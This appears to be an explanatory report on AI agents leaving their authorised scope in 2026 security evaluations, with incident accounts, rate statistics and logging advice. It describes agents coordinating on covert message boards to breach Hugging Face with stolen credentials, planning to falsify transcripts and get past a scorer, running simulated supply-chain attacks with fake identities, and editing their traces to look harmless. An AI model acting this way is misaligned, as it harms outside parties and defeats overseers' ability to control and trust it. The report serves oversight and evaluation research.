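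Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable and to state the scope in every prompt. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", not as claims about the environment. The instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, but an agent wrongly told that it has no internet access has a reason to dismiss evidence that it does.

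Most of the evidence so far comes from the organisations that ran the tests or trained the models. Irregular is investigating the exercises it built. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI also plans a review by METR. METR's findings could be especially useful on the fourth incident, which Anthropic has examined least.

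## How did OpenAI's test agents come to attack Hugging Face?

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved about 700 agents, whereas the agents in Anthropic's incidents worked alone. OpenAI had started its agents as separate runs and meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to leave each other messages and used it to share stolen credentials, discoveries and orders.

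Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The METR investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so the information about May and June, and most of the detail on the damage, comes from OpenAI.

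### The test and its setting

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent a program with a known vulnerability, which it must turn into a working attack that retrieves a flag. METR found that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. The prompts in Anthropic's exercises had set no such limit.

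Some of the tasks are impossible because some vulnerabilities are not serious enough to give an attacker the flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the targets. They did not intend this, but it is hard to tell in advance which vulnerabilities an attacker can exploit.

The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally and that could reach the internet. All the agents shared one copy of it, so an agent could see traces of what others had downloaded. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for the test and ran the agents without the standing instructions or automatic reviewer that its products use.

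About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The prototype was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of runs, some with budgets large enough to last for days.

### A note about a missing file

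The agents first made contact two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory asking for an upload. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login to Artifactory, so they did not have to break into anything.

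By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a weakness in Artifactory, partly by using information from the notes. A month later, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory, and their traffic brought it down on 4 July. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and started a clean copy of the service, which erased the notes. An internal team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people leading the response in July did not understand what the notes meant. Testing resumed on 7 July.

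Agents reached the internet again within hours. They also found a new way to leave messages, by putting them in folder names. The prototype had been in training while the earlier notes existed, and OpenAI thinks the training had rewarded such improvised communication in rare cases.

An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main message board late on 8 July. It had concluded that its task was impossible because the program discarded whatever the vulnerability could reveal, and it asked there for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

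### From the board to Hugging Face

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so submitting it would have been enough. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They therefore began several large projects to get past the transcript check they expected. Some tried to replace their targets with easier ones, some studied the scorer, and some looked for ways to falsify their transcripts.

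On 9 July, agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company. The application ran CyberGym, a related benchmark, and gave the agents more convenient access to the internet. The same day, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing transcripts of another model's attempts at CyberGym. It asked the board whether anyone had a login.

On 10 July, an agent called 38148c found and posted working credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally left in public view. OpenAI counts 14 of these credentials and METR two. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal files, including credentials for the company's production systems. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. At about 16:00 UTC, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on one of the servers. Less than 13 hours later, the agents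 had administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of connected machines.

A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process ended their runs but does not know what it was. The other agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, while investigating an alert about later activity on its network, and announced the connection the next day.

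### The damage

| Affected party | What the agents did |
| --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Ran commands on 41 production servers, took credentials for its databases, cloud accounts and messaging platform, and copied private data and four private code repositories |
| The Modal customer | Took control of its application and used it as a base for the attack |
| An account holder at a storage service that OpenAI does not name | Used the account to store stolen credentials and attack files |
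| OpenAI | Gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July and read 956 stored secrets |

The agents also put some of Hugging Face's private data, sometimes encrypted, in public datasets so that other agents could fetch it. They changed one of the company's private code repositories, but the change never reached its live product. Modal confirmed that its platform was not compromised.

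In its announcement of 21 July, which it later updated, OpenAI (2026) reports that agents used exposed credentials during the incident to enter four accounts, each on a different outside service. They only read two of the accounts, and used the other two to relay traffic or store data. OpenAI also reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data. The events of 19 July in OpenAI's own network were separate from the attack on Hugging Face, though some of the agents involved used material that earlier agents had left behind.

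According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences. He also asked the company to release the details of the attack for others to study.

### Who took part, and who gave the orders

Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, about 1,200 used the main board, and they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Most agents apparently never found the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined the attack.

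PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This successor divided the work among hundreds of agents. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and many of the agents it instructed passed on parts of their work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that originated with the successor. JAN183411 and a few others, not the successor, were the main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack, and they assigned agents to different parts of the intrusion.

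The agents often coordinated poorly. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Other agents overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause. METR could not determine how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. By 13 July, the agents had found no general way past the imagined check.

### Runs that gave up their own chances

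Some experiments could easily ruin an agent's own run. For example, an agent could shut down its target to see whether an easier version would replace it, but if none did, the agent would almost certainly fail its task. Agents could also leave behind a small program that would report to the board when the scorer ran. The agent that left it would never see the result, because its run would be over.

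The successor appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One recruiter argued that its target had no chance of passing anyway and that the result would help hundreds of others. Another agent accepted a test that might crash its machine, announced that it was doing so and never returned. The other agents then warned against repeating the test.

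These agents often described their choice as helping their peers, but many also thought they had little to lose, because they believed the scorer would disqualify any agent whose transcript already contained the flag. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that had first proposed reporting on the scorer removed its own program minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

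Since the scorer checked only the flag, some of the agents that gave up their runs could probably have passed.

### Knowing that it was out of scope

METR's analysis of between 10 and 30 transcripts found that agents often recognised that their actions were unintended. It found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was a legitimate part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The agents tended to argue instead that the task was impossible and that others were already taking part. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, the models usually treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

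METR describes one agent that noticed another had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, judged this to be malicious activity and decided not to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions several that refused, including one that wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Neither account gives the total number of refusals. At most about 50 of the 533 agents did not join, and some of those may just have been busy with other work.

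More often, an agent kept to one limit while ignoring a larger one. One agent that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines refrained, but kept using the stolen credentials. Another asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner and request access, and a peer vetoed this as social engineering. The peer was apparently 38148c, which had found the stolen credentials and first got into Hugging Face's files.

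A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had nobody to tell. The second reason is partly fair, since the runs were unattended, but those agents did not look for a way to report. Anthropic's research model always stopped when it had an official way to end an impossible task. OpenAI's agents might also have used such an option, but nobody appears to have tested this on the prototype.

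### Solutions or the scorer?

OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's first announcement described the agents as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", and its technical report also attributes the attack to a search for solutions. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

METR's best evidence is an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An AI system read their transcripts and labelled each agent's reasons for joining, and it could assign several to each agent.

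| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or transcripts of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Replacing or restarting the target | 25 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the top two reasons, since 97 + 89 − 100 = 86. When the system had to choose one main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not check these labels closely and considers the two motives hard to separate. A transcript of someone else's successful run could contain both a solution and clues about how the scorer had judged it.

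METR's explanation fits the situation better. Most agents already had the flag, and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution to steal. In its August summary, OpenAI largely accepts these facts and acknowledges that, in many cases, agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after finding the flag because of what they believed about the scorer. But it still calls looking up solutions a primary driver. That may better describe how the search began, since PHASEONE10841 first wanted a dataset of another model's attempts. METR's 100 agents joined later, after the first break-in had succeeded.

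What an evaluator should fix depends on why the agents attacked. Keeping the answers off the internet removes much of the reason to attack if agents are looking for solutions, but does little if they are trying to get past a scorer they do not understand. Telling these agents how the scorer worked would probably have prevented much of the attack, but they would then have submitted the calculated flag, and OpenAI would have recorded unearned successes.

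### What contact between runs adds

The agents on the board had no common parent agent to set their scope, as a team of sub-agents would, and most had different tasks. No one had authorised any of them to give instructions, but many followed each other's instructions anyway. In one case described by OpenAI, an agent stopped because it doubted that it should harm outside infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

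The agents later began signing messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. A signature can show which agent wrote an order, but not whether that agent had the right to give it.

Contact between agents also weakens the limits that evaluators place on each run. An agent normally stops when its budget runs out, but PHASEONE10841's notes let its successor continue where it had stopped. An agent that would never have found a Hugging Face credential on its own could copy one from the board. After one agent confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's internal files, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%. Even after all the runs had been ended, agents using a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and on 19 July used them to regain administrator access.

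The agents would probably have been willing to use other people's credentials even without the board. On 13 May, when the first notes had only just appeared, an agent looking for the protein file tried an exposed Hugging Face credential on its own initiative. The board may have had more effect on the scale and speed of the attack. No published experiment repeats the July runs without a board, so it is unclear how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face by themselves.

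To communicate, OpenAI's agents needed only a shared service where one run could write something that another could read. The agents in AISI's exercise similarly left messages on public websites for later runs. Putting agents on separate machines therefore doesn't isolate them if they share a package service, a cache or access to the same website. Any contact between agents also means that a passing score no longer measures what one agent can do by itself.

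### Why ordinary use is different

The July runs combined a prototype trained for persistence, tasks that demanded an attack and were sometimes impossible, very large budgets, and thousands of agents sharing one service. No person was following the individual runs. Someone who asks a coding agent to test a web shop does not normally create these conditions, so the number of agents in the attack is weak evidence of how often a single agent would do the same while working for a customer.

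The test agents also ran without the protections OpenAI uses in its released products. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when the model ran with ChatGPT's production harness and instructions. This suggests that the setting matters a great deal. But OpenAI calls related experiments preliminary, no outside group has confirmed the result, and OpenAI's wording ("can drop") may describe the best case.

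The prototype's training can't fully explain the attack, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, also took part. One Sol agent repeated the method for running commands on a Hugging Face server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack, but comparing the safety of the two models would also require knowing how many runs of each OpenAI launched and how many of those runs found the board.

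## How often do agents leave their scope, and what makes it more likely?

The incidents of 2026 prove that agents can leave their scope, but they don't show how often this happens. The rate also depends on how many runs there were, in how many of them the agent was able to leave its scope, and what counts as leaving. The published figures differ on all three points and range from about 1 in 23,500 runs to almost 3 in 10.

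### Six runs in 141,006 and ten in 122

In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found six (0.004%) in which Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of its 122 runs (8.2%). Much of the difference between these rates probably comes from how the two organisations ran and counted their tests.

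| | Anthropic | AISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs examined | 141,006 past cybersecurity evaluations | 122 attempts in one comparison of two cyber ranges |
| Internet access | Open by mistake in the runs that went wrong | Deliberately open in every run |
| What counts | A break-in to a real organisation's systems | Any unsanctioned action on the live internet |
| Runs counted | 6, of which 4 affected the same company | 10 |

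An agent can break into a real system only if it has some route to one. Anthropic's figure therefore combines two quantities:

incidents per run = share of runs with an open route × share of those runs in which the agent breaks in

Every run in AISI's test had an open route, but the share of Anthropic's runs that had one is unknown. If that share was small, 0.004% greatly understates how often Anthropic's agents take an open route when they have one. At AISI's rate of 8.2%, about 73 runs with an open route would produce six incidents.

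The totals also depend on what each organization counted. AISI counted attempts, and its most serious ones failed. Counting only successful break-ins would lower its total, possibly to zero. Anthropic's total would presumably be higher if it included failed attempts, and it also leaves out the fourth incident, which the company disclosed in September.

Anthropic's figure is mostly useful for showing how rarely its test setup failed in this way, and AISI's describes one difficult exercise with the safeguards off, so neither is an estimate of how often a customer's agent will leave its scope.

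### How AISI's runs divide by model

AISI used Mythos 5 in 43 of the 122 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. Both of Sol's unsanctioned actions came from one run, so the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions must have been Mythos 5's. Willison quotes extracts from AISI's technical report that give the same totals of 122 attempts and 19 actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
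| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the runs had been independent, a difference this large between Mythos 5 and Sol would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But they were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. That agent's decision could have raised the count for several runs.

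The zero count for the other five models is only weak evidence that they are safer. If each had about nine runs, a model with the same rate as Mythos 5 would still have a 12% chance of a zero count.

### A simulated supply-chain attack

AISI has since tested for the same kind of behaviour in simulations, without a live network. According to its list of publications, the September 2026 result was that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attack activity without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real target will later install.

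Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers and tested Astra before its public release. The agents created fake identities to deceive simulated developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

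If each model had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48. Astra would then have completed 14 attacks and Sol 3, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. GPT-5.5's true rate could be as high as 7%, so it might not differ from Sol's.

According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, and the model then proposed attacking targets outside the test. The 29.2% figure therefore applies to an agent that had been told that earlier attempts failed. An agent starting a fresh task might attempt such an attack much less often.

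Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Some of these attacks might not have happened if a supervisor had been available to say no. But Astra was wrong to treat the reply as permission, since "use your best judgement" does not add a system to the scope.

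AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, because Astra may have noticed that its surroundings were artificial and acted differently. This could raise or lower the rate, since a model that suspects a test might behave better to pass it, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Mythos 5 reasoned in the second way while on the real internet, which is a reason not to dismiss AISI's result.

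### OpenAI's tests rank the models the other way

OpenAI's system card for Astra, which reports its safety tests, describes the model as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra is much less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data, take excessive access or get around controls. Two of OpenAI's tests show a very large improvement, according to figures in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, and *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

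| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack in a simulation | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Went beyond the authorised target | OpenAI | 48% | 0% |
| Followed another agent's harmful instructions on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |

The LessWrong post compares how much Astra improved on Sol across several of OpenAI's tests. On a version of ExploitGym with a planted opportunity to misbehave, the misbehavior rate fell from 55.4% for Sol to 0% for Astra. The drop was smaller in realistic work settings, where Astra's rate was still a third to a half of Sol's.

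OpenAI also ran both models on more than 54,000 internal tasks in a simulation of how people use Codex. Astra triggered about half as many flags as the other model for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Less serious flags were almost equally common in both models.

The post concludes that OpenAI trained away the specific behaviours that had caused trouble without fixing the underlying problem, and says the results are hard to explain otherwise. This fits the pattern well, since the largest improvements are on tests resembling the Hugging Face incident. But Astra might also recognise a planted opportunity more easily than an ordinary one. A rate can also fall to zero on a test with one clear temptation while the agent still makes errors of judgement on messier tasks.

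Skill could also explain part of AISI's result, because a failed supply-chain attack does not count as a completion. If Sol started as many attacks as Astra but succeeded only about a fifth as often, the completion rates would be about the same as those AISI reported.

Some evidence suggests that Astra's attacking skills are much better than Sol's. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra completed AISI's hardest cyber range in all 11 uninterrupted runs, while Sol never did. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. AISI kept the internet off, so these results measure ability and don't show whether the models would have attacked outside systems. Skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate overall.

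OpenAI seems to have had further trouble with scope after Astra. It recently suspended the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and Punto Informatico connects the suspension to the same kind of behaviour.

### What a scope benchmark should measure

Some benchmarks measure ability, meaning whether an agent can leave its scope if it tries. For example, AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, from March 2026, tests whether agents can break out of a sandbox. Others measure propensity, meaning whether an agent leaves its scope when nobody has told it to, which is closer to what an operator needs to know. Propensity can be low in a capable model and high in one that lacks the skill to get out.

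Measuring an agent's propensity to leave its scope requires a task it can pursue legitimately, instructions that set a boundary, and a believable opportunity to cross it. The opportunity has to be artificial or closely supervised, because otherwise the agent could attack real people. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents in more open settings, argues that existing safety benchmarks are often too constrained and hard to map to real deployments. OpenAI's results support this criticism, because the difference between Astra and Sol depends heavily on which setting OpenAI used.

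Such benchmarks also draw their scenarios from known failures. AISI used information from earlier incidents to design its simulation and thinks the approach can grow considerably. It also warns that a full assessment would have to detect failures that no previous model has shown, and calls this an open technical question. A model that scores 0% on last summer's behaviour could therefore still overreach in a new way.

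### Tasks that nobody has solved

Agents were much more likely to seek help from other agents on tasks they could not solve. Over many attempts at ExploitGym, OpenAI's models never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board.

Suppose the agents discussed 100 tasks. Then 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks (47%) appeared on the board, compared with 7 of the 700 solved ones (1%):

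(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. This ratio doesn't depend on how many tasks the agents discussed, but it could be anywhere from 44 to 51 because the 93% is rounded.

The 47-fold difference is in the tasks that agents discussed, not in attacks on outside systems, so it does not show how much more likely an unsolvable task makes an attack. Part of the difference comes from the length of the run, because an agent that solves its task quickly has little reason to ask for advice and less time to discover the board.

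A task that no agent has solved may also still be possible. ExploitGym's developers estimated that 30% to 40% of the targets could not be exploited, but OpenAI's models found a correct answer to 78% of the tasks at least once. Either the estimate is somewhat high or some of the correct answers came from shortcuts.

Agents can overreach even when a task does not seem impossible. AISI's agents sometimes misbehaved when they had what they needed to solve the challenge. Still, two of the easiest precautions are checking that tasks are solvable and giving agents a working way to report any that are not. The reporting option worked well in Anthropic's replays.

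### Longer budgets

OpenAI gave its ExploitGym agents different amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than its products allow. Agents with more reasoning were more likely to probe their sandbox and eventually join the message board.

Part of this effect would appear even if the agent's behaviour never changed. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of starting to probe its sandbox in every ten actions. The chance that it does so at least once is 2% over a run of 200 actions and 18% over 2,000. Short test runs can therefore make a model look much safer than it would be when left alone for a day.

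The risk per action probably also rises during a run. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that over time they turned to more out-of-bounds methods, presumably because they had already tried the permitted ones. In the Anthropic incident involving a company with a real namesake, the agent also spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target before it left its scope.

Evaluators need large budgets to measure what a model can do, but smaller budgets reduce overreach, partly because the agent does less work. It would be better to report the rate of overreach per thousand actions as well as per run, and to show whether it rises late in the run.

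### Blocked tools

A task can also become impossible because something the agent needs is missing. On 8 May, four days before the first note on the message board, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried and failed to get online by attacking the package service, one of the few tools it could reach.

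OpenAI found that such probing was especially common when expected tools or internet access were unavailable or broken, which directly connects infrastructure work to overreach. The spreadsheet task had nothing to do with security, but the agent used an attack to get around the obstacle.

Giving agents the access they lack does not always keep them in scope. The agent that tried an exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May was allowed to use the internet in that run, and had already searched by permitted means and failed to find its missing file. AISI's agents also had internet access for downloading tools, but used it for other purposes.

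OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty training tasks, but that unstable infrastructure and the scale of training make it hard to catch them all. An operator running a single penetration test can much more easily check in advance that the browser starts, the login works and the package service has what the agent needs.

### Training that rewarded probing

In another training task, an OpenAI agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It could only send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs. As in the task of setting a post's timestamp, the agent exploited its environment and earned a reward. It found a weakness that gave it access to the original and copied the program.

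OpenAI searched its past training runs for similar behaviour and found that cheating and probing both became more common in runs that contributed to the Hugging Face prototype. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

Most of the cheating was milder and consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history. OpenAI notes that users sometimes want shortcuts, so it is hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating during training. This is even harder for security agents, because their job is to find unintended routes into a target. The training signal would have to distinguish clever attacks on the target from those on the test environment.

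The rising rates are consistent with training as a cause, but they do not prove it. The models were also becoming more capable, so they may have noticed more opportunities. OpenAI's report does not describe a comparison model trained on the same tasks without rewards for probing. METR's investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents, so this evidence comes from OpenAI alone. Anthropic's experiment with tasks that reward accepting failure is closer to a controlled test.

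AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to its list of publications, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI's training methods. But cheating is not always overreach, since an agent may spoil a test by looking up the answer on a website it has permission to use.

### Unclear scope

According to OpenAI's account of outside cyber tests of its models, AISI's prompt in July identified the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. But it did not specify how the agents could and could not use the internet. AISI had intended to authorise attacks only on the simulated networks.

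When instructions don't mention a system, an agent can argue that acting on it is acceptable because no rule forbids it. Punto Informatico reports that Astra sometimes justified its simulated attacks this way, and at other times argued that the attack was not dangerous. Instructions that permit only certain systems and forbid everything else leave less room for the first argument than a list of prohibited systems does.

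AISI tried this kind of wording in its simulation. It told Astra that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. ExploitGym's instructions were also clear about which vulnerability to use, but hundreds of agents ignored them.

Clear wording therefore seems to reduce overreach without eliminating it. An agent that exceeds an unstated limit may have misunderstood the task, but if an agent quotes the limit in its reasoning and continues anyway, rewriting the prompt is unlikely to be enough.

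Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that AISI's technical report names five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards. Unlike the other causes in this section, disabling classifiers removes something that might block an attack but doesn't necessarily make the agent more willing to attempt one.

### How much do the harness and prompt help?

In its most encouraging result, which is preliminary, OpenAI found that infrastructure compromises fell more than 100-fold with its production harness and prompt, compared with the simpler, more generic prompts it uses to evaluate research models.

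OpenAI's technical report describes the production harness as ChatGPT's in one place and Codex's in another. This may be a slip, but the two products give a model different tools and instructions, so anyone repeating the test would need to know which one OpenAI used.

A factor of 100 is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. It would reduce a rate of 50% to 0.5%, or 5% to 0.05%. At 0.5%, a company that runs 10,000 such tests would still expect about 50 compromises. Confirming a rate that low takes many runs, since 300 runs without a failure are still consistent with a true rate of about 1%.

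OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result does not show which mattered. Codex's prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. If that text accounts for most of the difference, other developers could easily copy it. But its effect might fade as a run gets longer, as the effect of Anthropic's scope reminder did after a few turns. The harness could keep repeating the limit, or it could help in some other way, such as by making the environment look less like an exercise.

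A prompt can also reduce overreach by making the agent less willing to do the task. An agent that refuses ExploitGym compromises nothing, but it is no use to a penetration tester. The drop in overreach would be more informative if reported with the share of tasks the agent still solved by the intended method.

The test covers only one benchmark, so it is unclear whether the same drop would occur on a live network, with another developer's model, or when other agents urge the agent to continue. METR's investigation did not examine OpenAI's planned remedies. Astra still triggered serious flags in the simulated Codex tasks, which were meant to resemble ordinary use, and this suggests some caution. AISI acknowledges that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour in its simulation, but thinks sandboxing and monitoring may also be necessary.

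### Outside security tests

Cases outside security tests show that agents can overreach without being told to attack anything, but they do not show how often, because nobody has published the number of comparable runs without an incident. Help Net Security reports that in September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned obscure German wiki message board* describes agents that used a small German-language programming wiki for about six weeks to share answers and ways to avoid detection. Outside researchers, who reconstructed around 18,000 posts, discovered this only months later, so the known cases are probably an undercount. *Emergent cyber behavior*, by Irregular, the company that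 built the exercises in Anthropic's incidents, describes an experiment in which agents at a fictional company researched documents, helped with writing and maintained backups. In some situations, they turned to offensive cyber actions. The experiment was a proof of concept, so it shows that ordinary office work can lead to such behaviour but not how often it does.

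## What must be recorded and watched while an agent runs?

An operator must notice that an agent has left its scope before they can stop it. In the incidents of 2026, noticing took anywhere from less than a day to about seven months. Anthropic had transcripts of its agents' attacks on real companies, but nobody had reviewed them thoroughly enough to notice. OpenAI received a correct warning two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and let the test continue. Records are therefore little use during a run unless a person or program reads them in time and has the authority to stop the agent.

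### Eight kinds of record

No single record covers everything an agent does. For example, the harness handles each tool call, but a program the agent started may keep contacting other machines after the call ends.

| Record | What it contains | What it alone can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript | Instructions, reasoning where kept, tool calls and returned outputs | What the agent had read before it acted, and the reason it gave |
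| Harness events | Starts, stops, errors, approvals, blocked calls and compactions | Why a run ended, and what the harness removed from the prompt |
| Host activity | Programs, file changes and new accounts on a machine | What a command really did, including after the tool call ended |
| Network traffic | Destinations, times and amounts of data | That one machine contacted another, whichever program was responsible |
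| Browser state | The page, the contents of forms and the logged-in account | What was on the page when the agent clicked, and what the click submitted |
| Credentials | Each use of a login or key, with its time and place | Whose authority the agent was using |
| Agent identifiers | A label for each agent and for its parent | Which agent's instruction led to an action |
| Outside traces | Accounts, messages, packages and files on other services | What strangers could see, and what remained after the run |

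Only the transcripts could reveal that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company. The network traffic would have looked the same if the model had thought the company was fictional.

Logs should include harness events, which are easy to neglect because they seem routine. METR still does not know why a large share of the agents in the Hugging Face attack stopped at the same moment on 12 July. It would know if the logs had recorded which process ended each run. Logging failed abort commands could also have alerted Anthropic to the agent that tried eight times to give up.

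Which addresses appear in network records depends on where the operator collects them. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal package service that they had permission to contact. Traffic leaving the sandbox would therefore have appeared to go to an approved machine. Only records collected at the package service or beyond it could include the outside addresses.

The credential records had a similar weakness, because all the agents shared one login to the package service. The service's log could show that an agent had done something, but not which one. In early July, OpenAI stopped giving new research runs this shared login. A separate, short-lived login for each run would make the record much more informative and let the operator cut off one agent without affecting the others.

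Credentials also helped connect OpenAI's agents to the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files from the outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the same storage account.

Parent and child identifiers are enough for a team of sub-agents, but not for agents that communicate through a message board, because those agents have no common parent. A reviewer would also need to know which messages each agent had read before it acted. METR had to reconstruct the times of the messages on the main board, and says a small fraction of the relevant communication was missing from its data.

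The traces an agent leaves on outside services may change before anyone examines them. In the AISI incident, the agent edited its earlier activity on GitHub to make it look harmless. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted. Investigators should copy this material before removing it, since it may be the only record of what those users saw.

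### One log entry

In the earlier example of a lost scope limit, a parent agent left out the rule against contacting a warehouse server when it gave instructions to a sub-agent. The harness could record the sub-agent's first attempt to contact that server like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 7 October 2026, 14:03:22.418 UTC | Matching records from different machines |
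| Run | Shop test 17 | Finding the tester's original instructions |
| Agent | Sub-agent 3 | Finding the right transcript |
| Parent | Main agent, action 41 | Finding the instructions that left out the limit |
| Action | Web request from the shell | Identifying the tool |
| Destination | Warehouse server, with its address | Comparing the action with the scope |
| Credential | Test customer 2 | Identifying the account without revealing its password |
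| Scope check | Not on the permitted list | Recording which rule applied |
| Decision | Blocked by the harness, tester notified | Showing who or what decided |
| Result | No data sent | Separating attempts from completed actions |
| Previous fingerprint | A short string of letters and digits | Detecting later changes to the log |

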